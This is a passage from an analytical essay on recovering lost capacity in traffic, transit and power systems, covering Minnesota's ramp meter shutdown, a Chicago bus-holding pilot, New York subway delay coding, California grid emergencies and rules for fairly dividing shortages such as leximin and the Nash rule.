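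| Vehicles per peak period | 14,442 | 13,168 |

During the shutdown, traffic fell by 9%, and the total distance vehicles travelled in the busiest conditions fell by 14%. Peak-period crashes across the metered network rose from 261 to 476. Darker evenings and worse weather would have raised them to about 377 anyway, so the consultants attribute only the further 26% increase to the shutdown.

The ramp meters improved travel time much less than they improved speed. A driver who waited at an average meter and then drove a whole test stretch lost almost as much time on the ramp as they saved on the faster motorway. The net effect on travel time varied widely between routes.

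| Route | Extra time on the motorway without meters | Time saved on the ramp | Whole trip without meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-494 southbound, morning | 4.9 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 2.1 minutes longer |
| I-35E southbound, morning | 3.6 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 1.4 minutes longer |
| I-94 westbound, afternoon | 3.0 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 0.2 minutes longer |
| I-35W northbound, morning | 0.8 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes shorter |
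| I-494 northbound, afternoon | 1.3 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 2.4 minutes shorter |

On the last of these routes the number of vehicles didn't change either, so the meters had made drivers wait nearly four minutes without letting any more people travel. Drivers noticed such differences between routes. Those on I-35W tended to tell interviewers that the shutdown had shortened their trips, while those on I-494 tended to say it had lengthened them.

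Cambridge Systematics estimates that metering saved the whole region 25,121 hours of travel time a year, or about 100 hours per working day. That time is worth $247,000, out of a total annual benefit of $40 million that came mostly from fewer crashes and more predictable trips. The estimate is cautious, since nearly half of peak-period drivers did not routinely meet a working meter and many drove much further than the test stretch. *Ramp Meters on Trial*, another analysis of the shutdown, found that metering on US 169 helped people who travelled more than three exits and hurt the rest.

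Traffic could have fallen by 9% without the motorways losing 9% of their capacity, because some drivers left earlier to avoid the peak, and others may have used streets where nobody was counting or stayed at home. The consultants found no significant increase on the parallel roads they monitored. The 14% figure is not a reliable measure of lost capacity either, because a queue that blocks exits upstream reduces the distance driven even if the bottleneck discharges as many cars as before.

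*Ramp metering and freeway bottleneck capacity* (Zhang and Levinson, 2010) compared 27 bottlenecks, places where queues regularly began, during seven weeks of the shutdown and during the same weeks of 1999, when the ramp meters were running.

| Average per bottleneck, afternoon peak | Meters off | Meters on |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns into queueing | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Time at high flow without a queue | 68 minutes | 119 minutes |
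| Flow during that time, vehicles per hour | 5,257 | 5,360 |

With the ramp meters on, flow was about 2% higher before traffic broke down and about 3% higher afterward. The second gain surprised many engineers, who had assumed metering made no difference once a queue had formed. Zhang and Levinson suggest that without meters, cars arrive from the ramp in bunches and force others to change lanes suddenly.

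Gains of 2% and 3% are small, but they add to the benefit of spending 51 more minutes at the higher flow. The long spells without a queue are also evidence against Kim and Coifman's objection that the flow before a breakdown cannot last. They don't refute it, because Zhang and Levinson counted any flow above the usual queueing rate as high, and these flows averaged less than 6% above that rate.

Traffic had grown between the two autumns, which could have distorted the comparison. To check for this, Zhang and Levinson compared the weeks just before the shutdown with the same weeks of 1999, when the meters were on in both years, and found no significant difference. They could make this check at only 11 of the 27 sites. Faulty detectors and other problems had already ruled out most of several hundred candidate bottlenecks, so their average may not hold for the whole network.

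Minnesota switched the meters back on in December 2000 at their fastest setting and later capped waits at four minutes. Motorway speeds were 5–10% lower in 2001 than in 2000, according to a follow-up summarised by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2002). Gentler metering and further traffic growth may each have caused some of the drop. About four in five drivers had told the consultants they wanted to keep metering in some form, and most wanted the state to modify it.

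### A learned controller on Chicago's buses

Joseph Rodriguez and colleagues worked with Chicago's transit authority to pilot a controller that advised staff on two live bus routes. They believe this was the first use of reinforcement learning in live bus control. *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* describes how the controller learned in simulation by holding buses for different lengths of time and measuring how long passengers waited and rode. To account for drivers who don't fully follow instructions, the simulation cut each hold at random by up to half.

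The controller could only recommend departure times. It sent them to a supervisor's phone, and the supervisor told the driver. Fixed limits kept the advice from making a bus too early or too late. The app also showed the even-headway rule's recommendation, in case the learned advice looked wrong.

The first pilot ran for five weekdays in October 2022 on route 81, which carries more than 8,000 riders on a weekday. A driver shortage had forced the authority to cancel 15–25% of the route's daily trips, and supervisors were already sending the next bus out early to compensate. During the pilot, they adjusted departures from one terminal on the controller's advice. The second pilot ran for two weeks in November 2023 on route 66, where supervisors held buses at stops along the way in the afternoon.

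Average waits fell in both pilots, but the number of buses changed too. If buses are equally irregular in both periods, the average wait should change in proportion to the mean headway, so the effect of extra or missing trips can be estimated and removed.

| Route and period | Trips a day, before and during | Wait before | Wait expected from the change in trips alone | Wait during the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
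| 81, morning | 20.7 and 21.2 | 7.25 minutes | 7.08 minutes | 6.62 minutes |
| 81, afternoon | 20.9 and 22.2 | 8.28 minutes | 7.80 minutes | 6.63 minutes |
| 66, afternoon | 43.3 and 41.7 | 5.13 minutes | 5.33 minutes | 4.83 minutes |

After this correction, the afternoon improvement on route 81 falls from 20% to about 15%, because there were 6% more trips during the pilot. On route 66, the improvement rises from 6% to 9%, because waits fell even though fewer buses ran.

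Rodriguez and colleagues also compared individual days. In the morning on route 81, the average wait on a pilot day with 21 trips was about the same as on earlier days with 23 or 24, which suggests that the controller's advice reduced waits about as much as two or three extra trips would have. But the controller made little difference on a pilot day that already had 23 trips, and each point on the chart is a single day.

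Even spacing also made better use of bus capacity. In the afternoon on route 81, the load that only one bus in ten exceeded fell from 65 passengers to 55. On route 66 it fell from 60 to 57. The researchers expected fewer people to be left behind at stops, but did not measure this.

Drivers often ignored the instructions. On route 81, supervisors gave instructions for 80 of 158 trips, and only 28 of those buses left within 45 seconds of the time given, a compliance rate of 35%. The further an instruction was from the timetable, the less likely drivers were to follow it. The authority had told them it would not enforce punctuality that week, but some worried about losing part of their break. On route 66, with a supervisor standing at the stop, compliance was 57%. On both routes, drivers who didn't comply tended to be more senior.

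Waits fell surprisingly far given that only 28 buses left as instructed. Many of the other drivers may have partly adjusted their departures towards the recommended time. In an earlier simulation that the researchers cite, holding kept 88% of its benefit with 50% compliance, as long as every driver was equally likely to comply. The benefit dropped sharply when the same drivers always refused.

The extra supervisor may also explain the shorter waits. Route 81 normally shared a supervisor with every other route at the terminal, but it had its own during the pilot. Rodriguez and colleagues had noticed that the usual afternoon supervisor managed departures less effectively than the morning one, and waits fell most in the afternoon. An attentive person with a watch and the even-headway rule might have achieved much of the same result. The pilot did not test that, and it had no comparison route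 without the new control.

Route 66 provides better evidence that holding itself worked. Waits did not improve at stops upstream of the holding points, but they improved downstream and stayed better for the rest of the route. A change in weather or passenger numbers would probably have affected both parts of the route. This result still does not show that the learned controller was better than a simple rule.

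### Overcrowding in New York's delay records

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs New York's subway, recorded delays caused by lost capacity as overcrowding. It attributed 4,222 weekday delays to overcrowding in January 2012 and 26,990 in May 2017, although average weekday ridership was only 8.5% above its 2012 level.

The New York City Independent Budget Office, which published these figures in October 2017, largely accepted the MTA's label. It argued that a transport network can cope with some congestion, but that delays can jump abruptly as crowding increases. Queueing theory supports this argument in general, but if it explained New York's delays, they should have grown fastest when the trains were fullest. MTA analysts had noted in January 2016 that the share of delays occurring in the morning peak, when crowding was worst, had fallen. They also noted that delays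 had dropped between 1994 and 2003 while ridership grew strongly.

The New York City Comptroller's *The Crisis Below* (2019) explains how the "overcrowding" label had spread. Most of the delays given that label came from two codes in the MTA's database. Staff used "insufficient capacity" for any late train whose crew could not point to a specific cause. They used the other code, for passengers holding doors, so inconsistently that it provided "almost no useful information", according to a 2015 internal analysis. The two codes covered about 570,000 delays in 2016 and 2017. For more than 140,000 of these, the written explanation was blank, stated only that the train was late, or cited unspecified congestion. In hundreds of others, it named a different cause, such as a track inspection.

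The MTA then made the bias worse by dividing delays of unknown cause among its public categories in proportion to their size. Overcrowding, the largest category, gained about 154,000 delays this way between 2013 and mid-2018.

Much of the real cause seems to have been a safety measure. In 1995 a train on the Williamsburg Bridge ran into the back of another, killing its operator and injuring more than 50 passengers. The MTA responded by lowering trains' top speed and fitting many signals with timers that brake trains approaching too fast. The Village Voice's *The Trains Are Slower Because They Slowed the Trains Down* reports that, according to an internal study from 2014, 13 of the altered signals delayed passengers by a combined 2,851 hours every weekday, almost twice the forecast. By 2012 the MTA had altered more than 1,200 signals, though not all of them slowed trains as much.

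The forecast was based on operators driving at the posted limit. Many of the timers give them only one chance to meet it. If they fail, the train stops, restarting it can take up to ten minutes, and the incident goes on their record. To avoid this, and because some distrust their speedometers, operators drive well below the limit. One told the Village Voice that a run on the A line had gone from seven minutes to about nine. The loss therefore depended on how operators reacted to the timers and speed limits.

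According to 2017 briefings for MTA executives, the altered signals had reduced throughput more than anyone had projected. Most of the evidence pointed to the signals and slower crews, according to an October briefing, though other causes had not been ruled out. The MTA told the Village Voice that the changes were for safety and would not comment directly on the 2014 study, which it had never finalised.

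Delays fell by 11% over the last few months of 2018. MTA officials credited a better understanding of what had slowed trains, particularly badly calibrated signals and unnecessarily low speed limits. Andy Byford, then president of New York City Transit, called the remedies "no brainers" that didn't necessarily cost much. This is weaker evidence than Minnesota's because the MTA was also carrying out a large repair programme, and a count of late trains doesn't measure how many trains an hour a line can carry.

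Newer signals may also have recovered some capacity. On the L line, computers continuously show operators how fast to go. From January 2015 to May 2017, about 92% of L trains reached the end of the line on time, compared with 67% for the whole subway. But the L also has its own track. On the 7 line, which had its own track but still used the old signals, 82% of trains were on time. If the 7 is a fair comparison, separate track accounts for more of the L's advantage than the signals do.

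### How a precaution comes to look like demand

A hypothetical train line shows how the mistake arises. Trains run every 120 seconds, so 30 an hour pass through the busiest station, each with room for 1,000 people. Demand is 28,500 people an hour, and everyone gets on. A new signal timer then adds ten seconds between trains, which reduces service to 27.7 trains an hour and leaves about 800 people on the platform each hour. The crowd slows boarding by another five seconds, which reduces service to 26.7 trains an hour and leaves about 1,800 people behind.

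Platform staff see a crowd, doors that won't close and trains that leave late. They report "overcrowding", which accurately describes the scene, but demand has not changed. Years later, the timetable allows for the slower running, and planners who never knew the old timetable treat 27.7 trains an hour as the line's nominal capacity.

| Figure used for nominal capacity | Shortage blamed on too little capacity | Shortage blamed on poor operation |
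|---|---|---|
| 27,700 passengers an hour, from the current timetable | 800 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 passengers an hour, from before the timer | 0 | 1,800 |

A temporary restriction is easier to recognise than a lasting one because service recovers when it ends, so staff can compare recent periods with and without it. New York altered its signals gradually, so there wasn't even a sudden drop in service to investigate.

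If the timer prevents collisions that nothing else would, the line can safely carry only 27,700, not the higher figure, and the operator needs longer trains or better signals to serve everyone. Without removing the timer, the operator can still check that it triggers at the posted speed and give drivers a second chance to slow down. Either step could recover some of the ten seconds without raising the speed limit.

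### California in 2020 and 2022

On the evenings of 14 and 15 August 2020, during a heat wave across the western United States, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) ordered rotating outages. Utilities cut off hundreds of thousands of customers for about an hour at a time. CAISO's *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020), written with two state agencies, found "no single root cause". The heat had pushed demand above what planners had prepared for. According to Greentech Media's *Final Analysis of California’s August Blackouts Yields Few Surprises*, planning rules also did not adequately account for the early evening, when solar power fades but people are still running air conditioners.

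Both of these causes were shortages of capacity at the hour it was needed. Another cause was closer to poor control. Utility Dive reports that the final analysis, from January 2021, also found that some electricity market practices had made the supply problem worse. Demand response delivered less than operators had called for, according to a slide in FERC's *California Heat Events Inquiry Presentation* (2020).

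Two years later California came close to repeating the outages. On 6 September 2022 demand on CAISO's grid reached a record 51,426 MW at 4:55 p.m. By then, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, CAISO had asked the public to save power from 4 to 9 p.m. and had called on its contracted demand response. Just before 5:30 p.m. it declared its highest emergency level. At 5:48 p.m. the state's emergency office sent a text alert to phones in selected counties, asking people to turn off anything they did not need. People made all these decisions without a learned controller.

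Demand fell quickly after the text alert. Bloomberg's *A Text Alert May Have Saved California From Power Blackouts* reports a drop of 1,200 MW between 5:50 and 5:55 p.m. CAISO's chief executive put the drop at about 2,000 MW over 20 to 30 minutes in the Los Angeles Times' *A text asked millions of Californians to save energy* (2022). The governor put it at 2,600 MW within 45 minutes, from an alert to 27 million phones, in Fox 11 Los Angeles' *How a phone alert might have saved California's power grid*. That is about 100 watts per phone, roughly what a large television uses.

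Estimates of the alert's effect grow with the length of time they cover, and the longer ones are probably too high, because demand had peaked almost an hour before the alert and would have kept falling without it. The drop in the first few minutes is the best evidence, since demand rarely falls so abruptly in an ordinary evening. That drop was a little over 2% of the day's peak, which was valuable on a grid with almost no reserve left.

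California had also added capacity since 2020. Cal Advocates (2022), the state's advocate for utility customers, counts more than 3,111 MW of new battery storage between July 2020 and April 2022. The state had also delayed retiring some power plants. Batteries supplied up to 3,059 MW during the heat wave, more than the governor's figure for the alert. Cal Advocates lists luck as another factor, since wildfires could have threatened important facilities.

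California therefore got through 2022 with both more capacity and better control of demand, and we can't observe how the evening would have gone with only one of them. The alert was also the first of its kind. People may pay less attention to the fifth urgent message in a week than to the first, so a planner who counted on 2,000 MW from every future alert would be taking a large risk.

### Computing that can pause

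A data centre can cut its power use far more predictably than millions of households, if its owner agrees. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study, Norris and colleagues (2025) estimated how much new demand US power grids could absorb if large customers accepted brief cuts. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 regions that cover about 95% of the country's peak. They added the same amount of new demand to every hour, and cut it back whenever the total would have exceeded the highest seasonal peak the region had already met.

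| Share of its yearly energy that the new demand gives up | New demand the grids could absorb |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76,000 MW |
| 0.5% | 98,000 MW |
| 1% | 126,000 MW |

A quarter of one percent of a year is about 22 hours, but because most of the cuts would be partial, they would be spread over about 85 hours a year on average. The new demand would keep at least half its power in nearly 90% of those hours.

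The calculation uses each region's past peak as its capacity, so it assumes that enough power stations are available whenever demand is high. That was not true in PJM in October 2026, when a third of its fleet was out of service. New demand that runs day and night would also raise demand in the mild months, when owners repair their plants. The study leaves out transmission limits within each region, such as those that kept PJM's generation from reaching customers in September. Norris and colleagues present their figures as a first estimate of what is possible. The figures are useful for that, but a utility can't use them to determine whether it can connect a particular data centre at a particular substation.

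A field test in Phoenix, Arizona, suggests that some AI jobs can wait when the grid is under strain. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) reports that software from Emerald AI cut the power used by a cluster of 256 graphics processors by 25% for three hours during high demand on the local grid. Each job was labelled with how much delay its user would tolerate, so the software could slow or pause the flexible jobs and leave the urgent ones alone. Training a model can usually pause for an hour, unlike answering someone who is using a chatbot.

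Emerald AI sells this software. The cluster probably drew a few hundred kilowatts at most, while a large data centre can draw a thousand times as much. The test also covered only moderate cuts. In the Duke study, the new demand would have to drop by more than half in roughly one in eight of the hours when it is curtailed. A data centre full of flexible training jobs might manage that, but one used mainly to answer users' questions would need batteries or its own generators.

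### A test an operator can run

To find out how much of a persistent queue better control would remove, an operator can start by comparing the rate the system achieves at its busiest time with its nominal capacity. The nominal figure should come from the original design or the best rate the system has sustained for hours, because the current timetable may already reflect lost capacity. The operator should also list every restriction staff have added since then and the reason for each.

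A gap between the two rates shows only that capacity might be recoverable. To find out, the operator lifts one restriction or adds one control for a trial period and measures throughput and the backlog. The backlog has to include people waiting to enter, such as drivers on a ramp or passengers behind a gate. Minnesota's engineers had paid little attention to the ramps, where half the effect of their meters occurred.

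| Throughput at the peak | Total backlog | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Shrinks | The change recovered lost capacity |
| Rises | Stays the same | New demand took up the recovered capacity |
| Stays the same | Shrinks | People travelled at another time, went elsewhere or gave up |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Capacity is missing, or staff did not apply the change |

The last row shows why the operator must also record whether people followed the new instructions. If two-thirds of drivers ignore a hold, as they did on route 81, a poor result is little evidence of whether the method works.

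A trial has to last long enough to separate a small gain from ordinary variation. Suppose throughput at the peak typically varies by 4% from day to day. An operator with a single bottleneck would need roughly 28 days with the change and 28 without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 3% gain, which is about what Zhang and Levinson found. With five days of each, it could reliably detect only gains of about 7% or more. Testing many sites at once shortens the trial, as long as they do not all share the same weather and accidents.

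Switching the control on and off in alternate weeks is better than running one long period of each, because the seasons then affect both about equally. Alternating daily would give more comparisons but leave travellers too little time to adjust. In Minnesota, some drivers began leaving home earlier after the shutdown, a change that a one-day trial would have missed. A trial of a learned controller should alternate it with both a simple rule and no control, and keep the number of supervisors the same throughout. Chicago could have run its pilot this way at little extra cost.

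Some restrictions are too dangerous to lift for a trial, but a metro operator can still send a test train past a signal timer at night, measure the speed at which the timer triggers the brakes, and compare the running time with the timetable. A power grid operator has no queue to measure and cannot cause a shortage on purpose, but it can ask a randomly chosen half of its willing customers to save power and compare their use with the other half's. This would have shown how much of the fall in demand on that September evening was due to the text message.

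## Rules for dividing a shortage

If demand still exceeds capacity after better control has recovered all it can, some people have to wait or go without. Every controller that handles an overload contains a rule for choosing them, even if nobody wrote it down. An engineer who connects the first stage of relays to certain circuits has chosen which homes lose power first. A hotline that answers calls in order favours people who can stay on hold.

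An optimiser that minimises total delay favours groups that need the least work per person. Suppose a storm causes two faults and a utility has one repair crew. The fault in town has cut off 1,000 customers and takes two hours to repair, while the fault in a village has cut off 50 and takes four. Repairing the town first results in 2,300 customer-hours of outage, against 6,200 if the village is first. The optimiser sends the crew to town, which seems right. But if new faults keep appearing in town, it can keep the crew there and leave the village waiting for days.

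Dehghani, Salimi and Nazaripouya (2026), in *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems*, make this objection to methods that minimise total outage time. Their optimiser divides the territory so that each crew can expect the same number of faults, including faults that have not happened yet. They tested it only in simulation. Equal numbers of faults don't guarantee equal waits, because a crew with a large rural area spends longer driving.

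### Three districts and 70 megawatts

In an invented example, districts A, B and C need 50, 30 and 20 MW, but only 70 MW is available. Each megawatt cut for an hour does 1 unit of harm in A, where factories can pause, 2 units in B, and 5 units in C, where many people depend on medical equipment at home.

| Rule | Power to A | Power to B | Power to C | Harm per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal proportional cuts | 35 | 21 | 14 | 63 |
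| Equal cuts in megawatts | 40 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Max-min (leximin) | 25 | 25 | 20 | 35 |
| Least total harm | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Critical users first, then proportional | 31.5 | 20.8 | 17.7 | 48 |
| Highest bidder first | 50 | 20 | 0 | 120 |

If districts need 100 MW and only 70 MW is available, equal proportional cuts give each district 70% of its need. The rule is easy to explain, and the operator doesn't have to judge whose need matters more. But a 30% cut that inconveniences a factory may be fatal for someone on a ventilator. A district can also get more power by exaggerating its need. If district A needs 50 MW but claims to need 80 MW, its share rises from 35 MW to 43 MW.

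Max-min raises every district's supply at the same rate until its need is met or the power runs out. At 20 MW each, C has all it needs, and A and B split the last 10 MW. No district with unmet need gets less than another district, and A gains nothing by exaggerating its need. Maximising only the smallest supply would also allow 20, 30 and 20 MW for A, B and C, because no district gets less than 20. Leximin breaks the tie by maximising the second-smallest supply, then the third, which gives 25, 25 and 20.

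A's residents could object that their district needs more power only because it has more homes. Suppose A has 50,000 homes, B has 30,000 and C has 20,000, and each home needs one kilowatt. Giving A and B 25 MW each then provides 500 watts per home in A and 833 in B. Max-min applied to homes instead gives every home 700 watts, so the districts get 35, 21 and 14 MW, the same as under proportional cuts. Two operators who both promise to help the worst-off first can therefore divide the power differently, depending on whether they count districts or homes.

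The least-total-harm rule first cuts the megawatts whose loss does the least harm, so A bears the whole shortage. This is hard to criticise if the harm figures are right. But if losing a megawatt for an hour actually does 2.1 units of harm in A instead of 1, the optimiser will give A everything it needs and cut B off completely. Total harm then differs by only 3 units between the two plans, 60 against 63, but B's residents go from full power to none.

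To protect critical users, such as hospitals and water pumps, the operator supplies them first and then divides the remaining power among everyone else. The table assumes that critical users need 10 MW in A, 10 in B and 15 in C. Few people object to the principle, but it is hard to decide who counts as critical, because each addition to the list leaves fewer people to share the cuts, as in Texas in 2021.

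### Turns, queues, prices and blame

Rotating outages suit cases where doubling the length of an outage more than doubles the harm, as when a house slowly loses its heat. If harm rises with the square of the hours, a four-hour outage in one district causes 16 units of harm, while one-hour outages in four districts cause 4 units in total. Rotation doesn't help people who can't go even one hour without power, and the harm from a one-hour outage differs between dinner time and 3 a.m.

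First come, first served requires no information about people's needs or incomes, and most people accept a queue as fair. But it favors people who can arrive early, live nearby or have the fastest software. The order of arrival can also reflect an earlier misfortune, as when a late train makes a passenger late to the queue for the next one.

Under scarcity pricing, the operator raises the price until demand falls to what it can supply. People then reveal which uses matter to them, and the high price attracts extra supply. But a bid reflects wealth as well as need. In the table, A's factories bid the most and C, the poorest district, bids the least, so its residents on medical equipment lose all their power.

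Pricing can be difficult even between companies. ACCESS's *Airport Congestion Management* (2009) discusses charging airlines for the delay they cause. Much of the delay a large carrier causes falls on its own flights, so an efficient toll would charge smaller carriers more per flight. Smaller carriers would call this unfair, so an airport might have to charge everyone the same. At an airport dominated by one or two airlines, a uniform toll would lead the large carriers to cut too many flights and the small ones too few.

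The last rule makes those who caused the shortage give way first. If A needed only 20 MW until a data centre opened there, the rule serves 20, 30 and 20 MW, the same split as the least-total-harm rule. The rule discourages people from adding load that the system can't carry. But it is hard to say who caused a shortage, because every megawatt contributes equally to the overload, and going by recency would blame a new family's heating as much as a new data centre.

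The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used something close to this rule in April 2026, when it limited Chicago O'Hare to 2,708 flights a day. Airlines had scheduled more than 3,080 for the summer. The FAA divided the total according to the schedules it had approved for 2025 (AirlineGeeks, *FAA Caps Flights at Chicago O’Hare*, 2026), so an airline's growth since then did not increase its share. The agency had concluded that the airport could not sustain the planned level and that disruption there spreads to other airports (FAA, 2026).

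### From a social rule to an objective function

An optimiser needs its rule written as an objective function, a single quantity to minimise or maximise. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives engineers a procedure for choosing one. The designer describes how much each person loses under every possible decision, then ranks the decisions. The ranking must meet three conditions: a decision that is better for everyone ranks higher, the order of two decisions doesn't depend on a third, and tiny changes in the losses don't overturn a clear preference. By an established theorem, any such ranking can be written as a single formula that combines the individual losses.

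The first condition excludes some popular measures. The Gini index, which measures inequality, rates losses of 3 and 3 as better than losses of 1 and 2, although both people lose more in the first case.

Many formulas meet all three conditions. Hall and colleagues choose between them by asking which comparisons between people the designer can defend.

| What the designer can compare | Objective |
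|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | Minimise the largest loss |
| Each person's own gains, but not one person's against another's | Maximise the product of everyone's gains over a worst-case benchmark |
| Gains and losses on a common scale | Minimise the sum of losses, weighted if some people have priority |
| Both the size of losses and who is worse off | Minimise the average loss plus a penalty for inequality |

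The second objective is the Nash rule, named after the mathematician John Nash. It needs the benchmark, so it relaxes the condition about third options. The first objective also needs an extra requirement to favour the worse-off.

In the district example, an operator is justified in minimising total harm only if they can defend the figures 1, 2 and 5. The procedure requires the designer to state that assumption. It can't show that the resulting rule is morally right, because someone with perfect information about harm might still want to protect the worst-off first.

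Hall and colleagues simulated a server that divides its transmitting power among three video streams. When it maximised the total frame rate, it gave all the power to the viewers who were easiest to reach. The Nash rule gave each stream equal power, and the worst-off-first rule gave each an equal frame rate, however much power that took. These controllers follow hand-written objectives and are not learned.

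Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, apply the approach to rooftop solar panels. At midday the panels can produce more than the local network can carry, so the scarce resource is room on the wires. Their rule chooses the largest fraction that everyone can have in common:

fraction = (amount allowed − fallback amount) ÷ (best-case amount − fallback amount)

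The fallback amount is what a household is entitled to regardless, and the best case is what it would have if it didn't share the network. If the three districts have a fallback of zero and a best case equal to their full need, the fraction is 70% and the result is equal proportional cuts. If the fallback is the supply for critical users, the fraction is 54% and the result matches the "critical users first" row of the table.

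Matt and colleagues show that four groups of published schemes for limiting solar output all use this rule with different reference points. They compared six rules in a simulation of five households in the Swiss municipality of Walenstadt, using artificial data for demand and sunshine. Minimising the total cut and applying the Nash rule both treated households very unequally, depending on their electrical distance from the substation. Equal cuts in kilowatts took some of the power that households would have used themselves. The common fraction also has a practical advantage, because residents who feel cheated can dispute a stated entitlement more easily than a formula based on logarithms.

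### Sharing hours

The district table assumes that an operator can supply part of a need. In *Fairly Wired*, Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi (2025) study households that are either connected or not, as in countries where demand regularly exceeds supply. They measure each household's benefit as the share of time it has power. Their algorithm looks for a leximin timetable, in which the household with the fewest hours gets as many as possible, then the household with the second fewest, and so on.

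If the three districts can't be split, A and B can never both be on, because together they need 80 MW and only 70 MW is available. The leximin timetable gives each of them half the time and leaves C on throughout. It uses only 60 MW on average, because 20 MW is idle whenever B is on. No timetable can have each district off for only 30% of the time. Utilities waste less of the supply by rotating outages among smaller blocks within each district.

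A household's share can also depend on its position on the network. In one of Hartman and colleagues' examples, three households need 2 kW each and the supply is 4 kW. The line to household 2 runs through household 1, while household 3 has its own line. Households 2 and 3 each get power half the time, and household 1 always has power because household 2 can't be connected unless household 1 is.

Finding the best timetable is difficult. Hartman and colleagues prove that even deciding whether every household can have power at least half the time is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that works for every large case. When supply is exactly half of demand, giving every household that much power requires splitting the households into two groups with equal needs. If the network branches like a tree, their algorithm can come as close to the best timetable as the operator likes in reasonable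 time. The result is purely theoretical and counts every hour of power as equally useful, which is more plausible for homes with batteries.

### Landing slots in the United States

When bad weather reduces the number of aircraft an airport can accept, the FAA holds flights at their departure airports. It sets an arrival rate and divides the time into landing slots. It then follows a fixed rule called ration by schedule, which lists the flights by their original scheduled arrival time and gives each in turn the earliest free slot. NBAA's *Ground Delay Program (GDP)*, a guide from the trade body for business aviation, shows an hour at Newark with 47 expected arrivals and room for 32. If the slots are evenly spaced, the 47th comes 88 minutes after the hour begins, so the last flight lands almost half an hour late.

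Airlines accept ration by schedule partly because the previous rule penalized them for reporting delays. That rule assigned slots by the departure times airlines reported. Kellogg Insight's *Which Plane Lands Last* explains that when an airline reported a mechanical delay, the plane's weather delay was added on top of it. Airlines therefore hid such problems, and the slot went unused when they had no other flight ready. Under ration by schedule, reporting a flight's current state can't change the initial allocation.

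An airline can also benefit from giving up a slot. *An Analysis of Resource Rationing Methods for Collaborative Decision Making* (Ball, Vossen and Hoffman, 2003) gives an example in which American Airlines cancels a flight with a 12:02 slot. Its next flight can't arrive before 12:07 and has a slot at 12:14. A procedure called compression moves three flights from other airlines two minutes earlier, which frees the 12:08 slot for American's next flight.

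*Assignment of Arrival Slots* (Schummer and Vohra, 2013) proves that airlines can't gain by misreporting to the compression algorithm, but also that the algorithm doesn't guarantee one form of property rights over slots. *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* notes that the algorithm can still discourage an airline from cancelling a flight.

Ration by schedule is also a leximin rule, applied to delay. Ball and colleagues report that it makes the longest delay as short as possible, then the next longest. Shortening one flight's delay would leave another flight with a new delay at least as long as the first flight's original one. European traffic managers use a similar principle, "first planned, first served", according to *A Sequential Planning Framework for the Operational Reality of Interacting Air Traffic* (2025).

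Flights that were not on the list when the programme began face longer delays. NBAA says such a flight receives the average delay of others arriving in the same quarter-hour, plus the wait for the next open reserve slot. This mostly affects operators who file late, such as those flying private jets, whom NBAA represents. Air ambulances get priority.

The FAA also exempts flights already in the air and those from distant airports, so the remaining flights absorb the exempt flights' share of the delay. Ball and colleagues found that in Boston in early 2001, this added an average of 11 minutes a flight for one carrier and 18 for another. An optimiser that counted each airline's exempt flights against its allocation would have reduced these figures to 2 and 5 minutes.

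The rule gives slots to flights regardless of how many passengers they carry. Jacquillat criticises flow management in general for this in *Passenger-centric Ground Delay Programs*. Suppose a plane carrying 50 passengers is due to land ten minutes before one carrying 300. Swapping their slots would save 2,500 passenger-minutes. But a rule that favours large planes would delay flights to small towns, because small planes serve them.

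### A held bus

Holding a bus also divides delay between groups of people. In the earlier example of a delayed train, a four-minute hold reduced total delay only if fewer than 120 people were on board. Suppose a bus with 200 people aboard faces the same gaps. A controller that minimises total delay would let the bus go, but one that gives priority to shortening the longest wait would hold it, because the hold cuts that wait from 16 minutes to 12.

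The answer also depends on how the designer weighs a minute on board against a minute waiting at the kerb. If waiting counts double, holding is worthwhile with up to 240 people on board. A learned controller needs the same weight in its training reward, where passengers cannot see it.

On a single morning, four minutes hardly matters. But if a route always holds buses at the same stop, the hold delays people who board before that stop every day, to the benefit of those who board after it. Two minutes on each of 220 working days adds up to more than seven hours a year. The operator could spread the delay among more passengers by changing the holding stop each week.

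### What fairness costs

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis gave the efficiency lost to a fair rule a name in *The Price of Fairness* (2011):

price of fairness = (greatest possible total benefit − total benefit under the fair rule) ÷ greatest possible total benefit

In the district example, suppose the benefit of a megawatt is the harm it prevents. The least-total-harm rule achieves a benefit of 180. Max-min on megawatts achieves 175, which is 3% less than 180, and proportional cuts achieve 147, which is 18% less than 180.

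Bertsimas and colleagues also calculated the largest share of total benefit that can be lost by dividing fairly. If each of *n* claimants could reach the same maximum benefit alone, the loss is at most 1 − (2√*n* − 1) ÷ *n* under proportional fairness (the Nash rule with a benchmark of zero) and 1 − 4*n* ÷ (*n* + 1)² under max-min on benefits.

| Claimants | Largest loss under proportional fairness | Largest loss under max-min |
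|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 10 | 47% | 67% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao and Ding, 2023) later tightened the limits and extended them to claimants whose maximum benefits differ. The worst-case losses are high when a few claimants use a lot of shared capacity for little benefit, like a remote house that occupies a repair crew for a day. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) suggests that the loss may be small when claimants benefit to a similar degree.

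In some simulations, dividing slots more fairly among flights did not increase the average delay. Ball and colleagues compared two ways of giving priority to flights that had already been delayed the most. One assigned a slot to each flight in turn, and the other assigned a flight to each slot in turn. Both used every slot and averaged 30 minutes of delay, but the most delayed fifth of flights averaged 103 minutes under the first method and 50 under the second.

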